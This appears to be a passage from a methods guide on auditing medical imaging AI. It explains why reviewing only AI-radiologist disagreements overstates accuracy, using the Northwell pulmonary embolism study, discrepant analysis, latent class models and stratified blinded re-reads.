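Hospitals that know their reports contain errors often ask experts to settle cases where the AI and the report differ. The Royal College of Radiologists includes this step in its in-depth audit. An auditor can also treat the AI and the report as two imperfect tests and use a statistical model to estimate how often each is wrong. Both methods remove some errors from an audit, but neither reliably finds errors that the AI and the report share.

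### 32,501 scans at Northwell

Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York studied 32,501 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism and reviewed the cases where radiologists and Aidoc's software disagreed. The radiologists knew Aidoc's results when they wrote their reports. The study appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, and Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes an earlier presentation of the work. The scans came from a network of 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres between September 2021 and February 2023. Each report had a required field stating whether the patient had a clot. The researchers compared these fields with the output of language-processing software and checked any mismatch by hand.

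The AI and the reports agreed on 97.8% of scans, according to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. Thoracic radiologists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them. They confirmed 483 clots that only the radiologist had reported, a figure given by the respiratory-care magazine RT, and 26 that only the AI had flagged, as RT Medical reports. Together with the published percentages, these counts imply the following breakdown, give or take a few scans:

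| | Scans | Clot | No clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both positive** | 2,717 | 2,717 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| **Report only** | 538 | 483 | 55 |
| **AI only** | 181 | 26 | 155 |
| **Both negative** | 29,065 | 0 (assumed) | 29,065 (assumed) |

Goldberg-Stein reported that radiologists using the AI had a sensitivity of 99.2%, or 3,200 of 3,226 clots. The AI had also flagged 2,717 of the clots the radiologists reported, but not the other 483. The radiologists missed 26 clots that only the AI flagged. The AI's own sensitivity on the same basis was 85%, or 2,743 of 3,226.

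This calculation counts a clot as missed by the radiologists only if the AI flagged it. If neither reported the clot, the patient counts as healthy. The 99.2% figure therefore depends on the assumption that none of the 29,065 scans in the bottom row showed a clot. The next table is a sensitivity analysis, which varies that assumption to show how much the result depends on it. It is not a finding about how many clots Northwell missed.

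| Share of "both negative" scans with a clot | Shared misses | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 99.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.1% | 29 | 98.3% | 84.3% |
| 0.5% | 145 | 94.9% | 81.4% |
| 1% | 291 | 91.0% | 78.0% |

If one in 200 of these scans had an undetected clot, the radiologists would have missed about 171 clots instead of 26. Their sensitivity would then be close to the 93.9% that *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection* (Hall, 2023) reports for radiologists working with AI in a prospective study. The two studies had different patients and methods, so this similarity doesn't show that one in 200 is the true rate.

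In any large set of scans, radiologists and the AI are likely to miss some of the same findings. Health Imaging's *Commercially available AI tool detects 76% of PE that rads initially missed* describes a retrospective study of another clot-detection tool. If the tool found 76% of the clots that radiologists had missed, both the tool and the radiologists missed the other 24%.

The assumption about the top row affects the AI's positive predictive value more than its sensitivity. If 5% of the 2,717 agreed clots were shared false alarms, the AI's positive predictive value would fall from 94.7% to 90.0%, but its sensitivity would fall only from 85.0% to 84.4%.

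### What disagreement review does well

The review at Northwell found 26 clots the radiologists had missed. Carey explains that staff amended the patient's report where necessary, which is a good reason to run such a review even if nobody uses it to calculate accuracy. The review was also efficient, because experts had to look at only 719 scans, about 2% of the total. The 483 clots the AI missed and its 155 false alarms are the cases a hospital or manufacturer must study to learn where the tool fails.

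Reviewing disagreements also supports some comparisons. If the adjudicators were right, the radiologists found 457 more clots than the AI. Clots that both missed cannot change that difference, because each one adds one miss to both totals.

Reviewing disagreements also makes the AI's sensitivity figure easier to interpret. Before the review, radiologists' false positives can lower the figure below its true value. The Northwell experts removed 55 of these. If they judged the disagreements accurately, the only remaining errors are findings that both the AI and the radiologist missed and false alarms that both raised. These errors can only make the AI's sensitivity look too high, so 85% is an upper limit.

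But the true value could be far below that limit. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, experts would review 460 disagreements and correctly side with the radiologist every time, yet the AI's apparent sensitivity would remain 89.9% when its true sensitivity is 80%. Even if adjudicators usually agree with the radiologists, that is not evidence that the radiologists resisted the AI's errors, because adjudicators never see the reports in which a radiologist repeated one.

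The 99.2% has a similar weakness because it mostly measures how often radiologists confirmed a clot that the AI had already flagged. They confirmed 3,200 clots in all, but the only evidence of their failures comes from the 2,743 that the AI flagged.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* presents a different result, obtained by running the AI on scans that radiologists had already reported. Experts again settled only the disagreements, this time among 3,316 patients. The AI had a sensitivity of 96.8%, compared with 91.6% for the reports. The radiologists had reported about 91% of the clots the AI found, compared with 99% at Northwell. The AI's help at Northwell probably explains part of that difference, though the patients and radiologists also differed.

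### Partial verification and discrepant analysis

Partial verification bias arises when researchers confirm the diagnosis in only some patients and the test results influence which ones. At Northwell, confirmation depended entirely on whether the AI and the report differed.

Leaving out the unconfirmed patients would make the AI's sensitivity look far too low. Among the 719 reviewed scans, the AI found 26 of 509 clots, or 5%, because the review excluded every clot that both the AI and the radiologist had found. Counting all the agreed cases as correct gives a sensitivity of 85%, which is too high.

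*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) found 51 statistical methods for studies that confirm the diagnosis in only some participants. A typical correction uses the confirmed patients in each group to estimate the results for similar patients without a confirmed diagnosis. Disagreement review confirms no diagnoses among the agreed cases, which make up the two largest groups, so such a method has no data from which to estimate their results.

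Laboratory scientists had the same argument decades earlier, when they began comparing new tests for infections with older, less sensitive ones. If the two tests disagreed, they ran a third, called the resolver, and corrected the results accordingly. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that this method, known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, usually overestimates a test's performance.

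The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests shows how reviewing only disagreements can make a new test look better than it is. In its example, 51 of 220 patients have a disease, and a new test finds 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The new test and an older one agree in 211 patients, but both are wrong in seven of these, missing six cases and raising one false alarm. Investigators then check the nine disagreements with a third test that is always right, which supports the new test in eight and the older test in one. After they correct the results, the new test appears to have found 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%, and to have raised no false alarms.

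The estimated sensitivity was more than 11 points too high, even though the resolver made no mistakes. Apparent agreement rose from 95.9% to 99.5%, and it could not have fallen, because the procedure can only turn disagreements into agreements. Even settling the disagreements by coin flip would have raised it. The FDA calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" and knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving disagreements alone. It advises against using the corrected table. Investigators can report the original table, along with what the resolver found.

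Some laboratories now investigate disagreements but leave the findings out of their performance figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, did this. By this standard, Northwell's counts of confirmed disagreements are useful, but the 99.2% is the kind of figure the FDA tells investigators not to calculate.

### An adjudicator who knows both answers

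The calculations so far assume the adjudicators make no mistakes. In practice, an expert who reviews only disagreements knows that either the AI or a colleague has made a mistake, and often knows which of them reported the finding. The AI's heat map can influence the expert just as it influenced the first reader, and experience only partly protects against this.

The radiologist's report can also sway an adjudicator, who may be reluctant to overrule a named colleague, particularly if this means amending a patient's report. An adjudicator who has learned from earlier reviews that the radiologist is right nine times out of ten may start each case expecting the radiologist to be right. These pressures favor the radiologist, while automation bias favors the AI, so it is hard to predict which side benefits.

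Laboratories have a similar problem when the test that settles a disagreement works in the same way as one of the disputed tests. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes four studies that used PCR, a method that detects genetic material, to settle disagreements between a PCR-based panel and older methods. The deciding PCR test generally supported the panel when only the panel had found a pathogen, as one would expect from two tests that share a method, but it more often supported the older method when only that method had found one. A radiologist who adjudicates another radiologist's report shares the colleague's training and sees the same image, with the same blurred vessels.

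The Northwell results also changed between presentation and publication. In December 2024, as Carey reports, the team counted 708 disagreements among the same 32,501 scans and found the AI right in 23% of them. The published figures are 719 disagreements and 11.3%. The number of clots that only the AI had found dropped from about 94 to 26, which raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 97.0% to 99.2%. The AI's total of correct flags hardly changed, from about 2,745 to 2,743. The team may have first classed some reports as negative even though they mentioned the clot, which would fit these totals.

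Still, adjudication errors threaten the result less than missed clots in the scans that nobody reviewed because the AI and the radiologist both called them negative. If the Northwell experts had wrongly dismissed a tenth of the AI's 155 supposed false alarms, the radiologists' sensitivity would be 98.7% instead of 99.2%. If one in every 200 agreed negatives contained a missed clot, it would be 94.9%. The drop is larger because there are 40 times as many agreed negatives as disagreements.

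### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Latent class analysis treats the patient's true condition as an unobserved (latent) variable and estimates the levels of accuracy that best explain the pattern of results, so nobody has to decide who was right in each case.

In the Northwell counts, radiologists reported 2,717 of the 2,743 clots that the AI found, or 99.05%. Assuming that they were as likely to find a clot when the AI missed it as when the AI flagged it, the 483 clots they reported that the AI missed would be 99.05% of about 488, leaving only about five that both missed. This estimate doesn't require reviewing any scans on which the AI and radiologists agreed, but it depends on that assumption.

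The Hui–Walter model, published in 1980, extends this reasoning to false alarms. It uses two tests, here the AI and the report, in two groups of patients. For each group, the auditor counts the scans that are positive on both tests, on the AI alone, on the report alone, and on neither. The four counts add up to a known total, so only three are independent. That is too few to determine five unknowns: the prevalence of the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. A second group adds three independent counts but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are now six independent counts and six unknowns.

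If *p* is the prevalence in a group, and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity of the AI (1) and the report (2), the share of scans on which both are positive is:

*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂)

The first part counts the patients in whom both tests correctly find the disease, and the second counts those in whom both raise a false alarm. The other three shares have similar equations, and *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) gives the general form for any number of tests. The equations also have a mirror-image solution, with the healthy and diseased patients swapped, which analysts exclude by requiring both tests to do better than chance.

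The model works only if each test is equally accurate in both groups and the prevalence differs between them. At Northwell, 7% of emergency scans, 7% of outpatient scans and 13% of inpatient scans were positive. Pairing emergency patients with outpatients would not work because their equations would be nearly identical. Inpatients could serve as the second group, but they may have larger clots or poorer images, which would make the accuracy of the AI and the radiologists differ between the groups.

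### How deference misleads the model

Multiplying *Se*₁ by *Se*₂ assumes conditional independence. Among patients who have the disease, a miss by the AI must not make a miss by the radiologist more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among healthy patients. Radiologists who defer to the AI violate this assumption because they repeat some of its errors.

To see the effect, take the earlier example in which the radiologists also make mistakes of their own. When they see the AI's output, they drop half of their findings on unflagged scans and accept a fifth of the flags they would otherwise have dismissed. Suppose an auditor has very large samples from a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease and from another with a different prevalence. Solving the Hui–Walter equations gives these results:

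| | True value | Measured against reports (10% prevalence) | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI sensitivity, output hidden** | 80.0% | 73.2% | 80.0% |
| **AI sensitivity, output visible** | 80.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| **Report sensitivity, output hidden** | 90.0% | n/a | 90.0% |
| **Report sensitivity, output visible** | 82.6% | n/a | 92.5% |

When the AI's output is hidden from radiologists, the model corrects the audit perfectly. When they can see it, the model's estimate of the AI's sensitivity is further from the truth than the uncorrected audit's. The model also estimates the reports' sensitivity at 92.5%, although deference to the AI has reduced their true sensitivity from 90% to 82.6%. The estimated specificities are too high as well.

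This happens because the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Two tests that err independently will rarely make the same mistake, so frequent agreement implies that both are usually right. Radiologists who copy the AI also agree with it often, but they repeat its mistakes. If they instead distrusted the AI and reacted against it, the bias would tend to be in the opposite direction.

The auditor would get no warning if the assumption were wrong, because this example has six unknowns and six independent counts. The solution therefore reproduces the data exactly and leaves no information to test the assumption.

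Adding more tests lets researchers check the model's fit, but the checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of the two linked tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Larger samples narrowed the model's 95% intervals around these biased estimates, and with 5,000 patients the intervals contained the true sensitivities of the linked tests only about 5% of the time.

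Okkaoglu and co-authors also tried a standard diagnostic plot meant to show which tests depend on each other. It identified the right pair in 12.1% of datasets and wrongly suggested a link between the two independent tests in 64.9%. Because the linked tests agreed so often, the model overestimated their accuracy, and its estimates then failed to match the agreement between the other two. In a radiology audit, such a plot could make two sound, independent readings look linked while showing a good fit for the AI and the reports that copied it.

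### Models that allow for dependence

A latent class model can include dependence between tests. One method adds a covariance term, which measures how much more often both tests are positive than independence would predict. Another gives each patient an unobserved level of difficulty that affects several tests at once, which suits faint clots that both the AI and the radiologist tend to overlook.

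The first method needs two covariances between the AI and the report, one for patients with the disease and one for those without it. That makes eight unknowns, but two hospitals provide only six independent counts. Adding a third hospital doesn't solve this, even though it adds three counts and only one unknown. If accuracy and deference are the same everywhere, each hospital's results are a mixture of the same two patterns, one from patients with the disease and one from those without it. Two hospitals already show how the results change with the mixture, so the third shows only where its own mixture falls relative to theirs. If deference varies between hospitals, each new hospital also adds more unknowns.

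A third test whose errors are independent of the other two could, in principle, supply the missing information. Using it in two groups of patients would give 14 independent counts for ten unknowns. Another radiologist reading the same images would only partly qualify, because some cases are hard for everyone and the errors would not be fully independent. Confirmed diagnoses for some of the cases where the AI and the radiologist agreed would also work. Bayesian versions of the model can instead use outside estimates, such as deference rates from experiments, but the answer then depends heavily on those estimates.

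Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for dependence between tests' errors even when researchers are unsure whether it exists. They simulated four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture whose errors were independent of theirs. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients and the model ignored this, it treated some infections that only the culture found as false alarms, and so underestimated the culture's specificity. A model could likewise underestimate the specificity of an independent radiologist who found clots that both the AI and the original reports had missed.

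Keddie and colleagues also found that a model assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect reference as perfect. In the example above, the model did worse than the uncorrected audit. The results differ because the simulation by Keddie and colleagues included an independent test, whereas an auditor with only AI outputs and reports has none.

Even a flexible model can leave much uncertainty. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients. The estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74% across the forms of dependence they assumed between the tests. Model fit may not show which estimate is right. The FDA warns that models can fit the data equally well and still give very different accuracy figures, and it recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions.

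### Reporting a range

An auditor who has only AI outputs, reports and adjudicated disagreements can follow the same advice without a complicated model. The review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describes a method that gives upper and lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity instead of single values.

Without any assumptions, the bounds on the AI's sensitivity would be too wide to be useful. If all 29,065 of Northwell's agreed negatives were missed clots, the sensitivity would be 8.5%, which is implausibly low. A useful range requires a judgement about how often radiologists defer to the AI.

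Suppose the deference rate for AI misses is *q*. The 483 clots that radiologists reported without the AI's help are then the share 1 − *q* that survived, and the number they would have found alone but left out is:

copied misses = 483 × *q* / (1 − *q*)

| Deference rate for AI misses | Copied misses | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.1 | 54 | 97.6% | 83.6% |
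| 0.2 | 121 | 95.6% | 82.0% |
| One third | 242 | 92.3% | 79.1% |
| 0.5 | 483 | 86.3% | 74.0% |

This table is another sensitivity analysis, and its lower rows use the range of a third to a half from the experiments on AI misses. It leaves out clots that the radiologists would have missed even without the AI, so the true sensitivities at any deference rate could be lower than the table shows.

Radiologists at Northwell may have deferred to the tool less often than those in the experiments, which used mammograms and chest X-rays. A tool that mainly moves urgent scans up the worklist may influence radiologists less when it finds nothing than one that marks every suspicious spot. A deference rate of one half would also have lowered the rate of diagnosis. Northwell's radiologists reported clots in about 10.0% of scans, and adding the 483 misses they would have copied at that deference rate raises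 the figure to 11.5%. The hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors studied saw no such fall after it introduced its own clot-detection tool, although false alarms that radiologists accepted could have hidden one.

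## Blinded re-reads

The accuracy figures from Northwell depended on an assumption about 29,065 scans that nobody had re-read. A hospital can test that assumption by having radiologists re-read a sample of such scans without seeing the AI's output or the original report. The new readings then serve as the reference standard for both the AI and the original report.

### What the new readers must not see

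New readers shouldn't see the AI's output or the original report, because both can sway readers just as they can sway adjudicators. They shouldn't know what happened to the patient later. Someone who knows that the patient came back after a week with a large bleed will search the first scan harder, and may find a trace that nobody could reasonably have reported at the time. Readers also shouldn't know which cell of the audit table a scan came from, or what the other readers decided.

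In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists read 229 CT examinations without access to the AI's output or the initial readings. They looked at the AI's output only afterwards, in a separate error analysis, so they could investigate its mistakes without changing the reference. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* used a weaker method, with three senior radiologists settling the diagnosis by discussion whenever the AI disagreed with the radiologists. The AI's output therefore influenced which diagnoses the panel reconsidered. The researchers also excluded cases that the panel found equivocal, which are probably the ones where software and people make the most mistakes.

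Re-readers may still see the AI's output after its window is closed. The software in the 229-scan study saved its results as outlines and structured reports in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and a viewer may load such files along with the scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of bleeding in the brain, shows several AI overlays next to the unmarked originals. Staff can leave overlays out of a copy only if they know the overlays exist. The first radiologist's arrows and measurements may also remain with the scan, and the worklist may still label it urgent. The safest approach is to export only the original images under a new case number and have someone who won't be reading them check for leftover marks.

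The wording of the request can also reveal the finding, as in "Known pneumothorax, check drain position". Deleting the whole request would avoid this, but it would also remove the history that radiologists normally use. A reasonable compromise is to keep what the referring doctor knew before the scan and remove anything that came from the AI, the report or later events. Editing the request cannot hide a chest drain that is visible on the X-ray, so an auditor may want to report such cases separately.

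### Sampling all four cells of the audit table

The simplest plan is to re-read a random sample of all scans, but the sample will contain very few cases if the disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a random sample of 346 chest X-rays with only four pneumothoraces, of which the AI found three. That is a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%.

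In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the scans into groups and chooses how many to draw from each. The four cells of the audit table make natural groups. Each re-read scan has a weight, the number of scans in its cell that it represents, which equals the size of the cell divided by the number of scans re-read from it.

The table below applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 scans, in which the report-based audit gave a sensitivity of 89.9% when the true figure was 80%. It assumes that the new readers make no mistakes and that the sample contains the expected number of cases.

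| AI and original report | Scans | Re-read | Disease found | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both positive** | 890 | 300 | 270 | 2.97 | 801 |
| **AI only** | 360 | 360 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Report only** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| **Both negative** | 8,650 | 600 | 7 | 14.42 | 101 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,360 | 377 | | 1,002 |

The seven misses among the 600 agreed negatives scale up to about 101. The AI found an estimated 801 of 1,002 cases, a sensitivity of 79.9%. Its estimated specificity is 95.0% and its estimated positive predictive value is 64.1%, both also close to the true values. The same readings show that the original reports contained about 90% of the real cases.

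Leaving out the weights would give a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 60%, because the sample contains far too many disagreements. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in algorithms that search health records for a disease. They simulated reviewers who checked every patient the algorithm had flagged but only a sample of the rest. Ignoring the sampling overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.1. Whether sensitivity comes out too high or too low depends on which cells the auditor samples most heavily.

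The weights are valid only if staff draw the scans at random within each cell. If they chose agreed negatives that looked interesting, they would probably find more than seven misses, and multiplying by 14.42 would exaggerate the total.

Shared misses are hard to find even with stratified sampling, because nothing distinguishes them from the thousands of normal scans around them. In this example, a simple random sample of 1,360 scans would include about 1,176 agreed negatives and estimate sensitivity almost as precisely as the stratified one. The auditor would do better to re-read fewer agreed positives, which hardly affect the uncertainty about sensitivity, and more agreed negatives.

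An auditor might also review more of the cases where the AI's suspicion score was just below the threshold for a flag. Tang and colleagues tested a similar idea by using a pilot sample to decide whether to review more high-risk patients. Even when the missed cases were strongly concentrated in the high-risk groups, confidence intervals narrowed by only about 4%. The method gave no consistent benefit on the records of 3,336 breast cancer patients.

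### When readers find few misses or none

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on seven misses in 600 scans, and another random sample could easily have contained four or eleven. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41 to 208 shared misses among the 8,650 agreed negatives, which puts the tool's sensitivity between about 72% and 85%. This is enough to show that the report-based figure of 89.9% was too high, but not to distinguish a tool with a sensitivity of 75% from one with 83%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 2,000 re-reads of agreed negatives instead of 600.

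In the breast cancer records, estimates from small samples could be far from the true value. Reviewers had checked every patient's chart for a recurrence, so Tang and colleagues could draw samples repeatedly and compare each estimate with the algorithm's true sensitivity. That sensitivity was 63.0% for recurrences within three years. With random samples of 125 unflagged patients, 95% of the estimates fell between 45.2% and 87.2%.

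A small sample may also contain no misses. If a department re-read only 100 of the 8,650 agreed negatives, it would have about a 31% chance of finding none of the 100 patients whose disease both the AI and the report had missed.

By the rule of three, if readers find no misses in *n* randomly chosen scans, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. At a miss rate of *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

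Finding no misses in 600 scans is therefore consistent with a miss rate as high as 0.5%. At that rate, the 8,650 agreed negatives would include 43 shared misses, and the AI's sensitivity would be 84.8%, compared with 88.9% if there were none. Tang and colleagues use a stricter version of this calculation that allows a 2.5% chance of error and accounts for the limited number of scans, which gives an upper limit of 51 misses.

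If 600 re-reads at Northwell had revealed no misses, there would have been at most about 145 shared misses. The radiologists' sensitivity would then have been at least 94.9%, assuming the experts had judged the disagreements correctly. The experts reviewed 719 disagreements, more than the number of re-reads this would have required.

The same calculation applies when several readers and tools agree. In the comparison of three algorithms, two radiologists and all three AI tools called 3,517 of 3,902 scans negative. Adjudicators reviewed only the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds. A missed bleed is less likely after five negative readings than after two, but the number missed is still unknown. Even if 600 of the 3,517 scans were re-read and no miss was found, up to about 18 missed bleeds could remain.

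### How many readers, and how they settle differences

Weighting magnifies the readers' mistakes as well as the misses they find. Each false positive among the 600 agreed negatives adds about 14 nonexistent cases and lowers the AI's estimated sensitivity by about one percentage point. A reader with a specificity of 99% would make about six such mistakes.

The next table shows how the number of readers and the rule for combining their answers affect the result. It assumes that each reader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and that readers make mistakes independently. The AI's true sensitivity is still 80%.

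| Scan counts as diseased if | Panel's sensitivity | Panel's specificity | Estimated AI sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reader says so | 90.0% | 99.00% | 73.2% |
| Either of two readers says so | 99.0% | 98.01% | 68.5% |
| Both of two readers say so | 81.0% | 99.99% | 79.9% |
| At least two of three say so | 97.2% | 99.97% | 79.8% |

Accepting a finding that either of two readers reports gives the worst estimate, even though this rule misses the least disease. Its false positives are concentrated among the agreed negatives, where each one carries the largest weight. Requiring both readers to agree misses many findings but works well here, because it misses the same share of the findings the AI detected as of those the AI missed, and the two effects cancel. Real panels probably overlook more of the faint findings that the AI also missed, so a majority of three is safer because it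 leaves fewer findings undetected.

Many published expert panels have only two or three members. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies from across medicine. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how the panel handled disagreements, and 53 stated whether the experts had seen all the test results.

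Two of those studies used staged unblinding, in which the panel makes one diagnosis without the result of the test under evaluation and a second one after seeing it. In an AI audit, the first diagnosis would serve as the reference, and any difference between the two would show how much the AI swayed the panel.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies seeking clearance for detection software, recommends that the clinicians who set the reference should not also be readers in the software's study. It also recommends that companies describe how many of these clinicians there were, their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received, the patient information they used, and how their answers were combined. A hospital could keep the same records for an audit, and should also make sure nobody re-reads a scan they originally reported.

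Readers should record their answers before any discussion, so that a senior colleague can't sway the others. If they disagree, they can vote or ask another expert. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* used a majority vote among five emergency physicians, with a cardiologist to settle cases that had no majority. The cardiologist also checked a random sample of ECGs that the majority had called negative. Without this check, the cardiologist would see only disputed cases, and the panel would miss errors that most of its readers shared, just as an audit that reviews only disagreements misses shared errors.

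### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually report a panel's consistency as kappa, which measures how much more often readers agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) cites a study in which two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays. They agreed on 78% of teeth, with a kappa of 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement of 78% and a kappa of 0.56 imply a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) is 0.56.

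Kappa is harder to interpret when almost every scan is normal. Suppose two radiologists re-read the 600 agreed negatives and each reports disease in seven, but only two scans are on both lists. They agree on 590 of the 600 scans, or 98.3%. But they would agree on 97.7% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.28. Here the low kappa is a useful warning, because the two radiologists rarely reported disease in the same scan.

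Kappa also depends on how the auditor chose the cases. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a literature review in which an independent rater checked 120 papers that an automatic rule had included and 120 that it had excluded. The equal groups kept chance agreement at 50%. When the researcher weighted the groups by their real sizes, the rule's sensitivity rose from 87.2% to 93.8% and its specificity fell from 70.8% to 52.1%. Likewise, an auditor who calculates kappa on an enriched sample should not expect the same value in ordinary work.

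### The knee X-ray panel

The student experiment by Baltay and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the panel. The panel, a radiologist and two trainees, re-read the 50 knee X-rays and graded them for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4, without seeing the students' answers or each other's grades. The researchers added ten X-rays that included more borderline cases, to discourage the panel from treating every image as a yes-or-no question. The panel then met to settle its differences.

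AI help raised the students' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points measured against the original labels, but by only 2.4 points measured against the panel, which considered 27 of the X-rays clear enough to count. The smaller gain was not significant in the main statistical model (p = 0.178), but it was significant in a simpler test that compared each student's two scores (p = 0.037). Even with AI, the students scored only 80.8% against the panel. This is just 3 points more than a student would have scored by always answering "arthritis", because 21 of the 27 X-rays (77.8%) showed arthritis.

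Much of the drop in AI's measured benefit came from leaving out the 23 X-rays that the panel could not classify, rather than from errors in the original labels. On the remaining 27 X-rays, the original labels also showed only a small gain that was not significant. Most of the benefit had come from the 23 unclear X-rays, where seeing the AI's answer led students to correct 116 wrong answers and change 26 right answers to wrong ones, judged by the original labels. The labels made some difference too, because Baltay and colleagues found no significant gain when they repeated the analysis with all 50 X-rays, counting the unclear ones first as normal and then as arthritis.

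The panel was not reliable enough to show which reference was right. Its kappa was 0.181 on the five-grade scale and 0.381 for the presence or absence of arthritis. Kappa was 0.517 on the 27 clear X-rays, but leaving out the hardest images was bound to improve agreement. The readers' grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time, so they often disagreed about where mild arthritis begins. After discussion, they sometimes gave different final grades to X-rays that had received identical sets of individual grades.

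Estimates of deference also changed with the reference, even though the students' answers stayed the same. Under the original labels, students accepted a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of AI-assisted readings. The figure fell to 11.4% when the researchers counted only the 27 clear X-rays, and to 7.8% when they also used the panel's labels.

Readers can also change their minds between sessions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared five readers' judgements of cell nuclei in breast cancer images, made first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. In 19.6% of 5,188 pairs of judgements, the reader agreed with a separate AI system in one session but not in the other. Average agreement was 54.7% in both sessions because changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out. The design can't separate the effect of the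 suggestions from practice or ordinary inconsistency.

The confidence interval for the 600 re-reads, 72% to 85%, reflects uncertainty from the sampling of scans but not from the choice of readers. Different readers might have found four misses in the same scans, or ten. Having a second panel read some of the scans would show how much the estimate depends on who reads them.

### Findings that the image does not show

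Blinding keeps the AI's output away from the readers, but they still look at the same image as the AI, so both will miss a lesion that the image doesn't show. Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed 44 studies of AI for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33, the reference was a human reading of the same image that the AI had analysed, and in one other they couldn't determine the reference. They found no study that described using the AI's output to produce the human labels, so better blinding would not have solved this problem.

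In a study of human jaws from cadavers, readers detected 27% of the diseased roots on a single digital X-ray and 89% with cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. The study used tissue examined under a microscope as the reference. Readers can therefore agree closely and still miss most of the disease, so a high kappa, which measures agreement, does not show that their readings are correct.

The choice of reference may have had a large effect on the measured sensitivity of one commercial family of dental AI tools. It was 92.3% in a study that used readings of the same X-rays as the reference, but 47.9% in another where two specialists read cone-beam CT scans without seeing the AI's output. Clinicians in the second study reached 65.3%. The first study had only 60 teeth and the second had 339, and their patients differed, so the reference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The review is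 also limited because the researchers coded the studies with help from a language model and without a second human coder. They present the counts as a description of these 44 studies only.

A blinded re-read of the same image can establish whether the AI found what an expert could see, but not how much disease was invisible on the image. If another 100 patients in the 10,000-scan example had disease that didn't show on their scans, the re-read would still give a sensitivity of about 80%, but the AI would have found only 800 of 1,100 cases, or 73%. Pathology or a more sensitive scan can reveal such cases, though judging the AI against them may require it to find disease that no reader could see on the image. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT to confirm nodules and masses and also had experts judge whether they were visible on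 the chest X-ray.

Faint but visible findings cause the same problem to a lesser degree. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found only 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, even without its help. A panel with the same difficulty would leave some shared misses uncounted and overestimate the AI's sensitivity.

### Missing context and unusual expectations

New readers may know less about the patient than the radiologist who wrote the report. The emergency physicians in the heart-tracing study saw only the tracing, with no symptoms, blood tests or other results. This protected them from hints about the diagnosis but also removed information that doctors normally use. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate when they saw the patient's history. A panel without that history may overrule a correct report.

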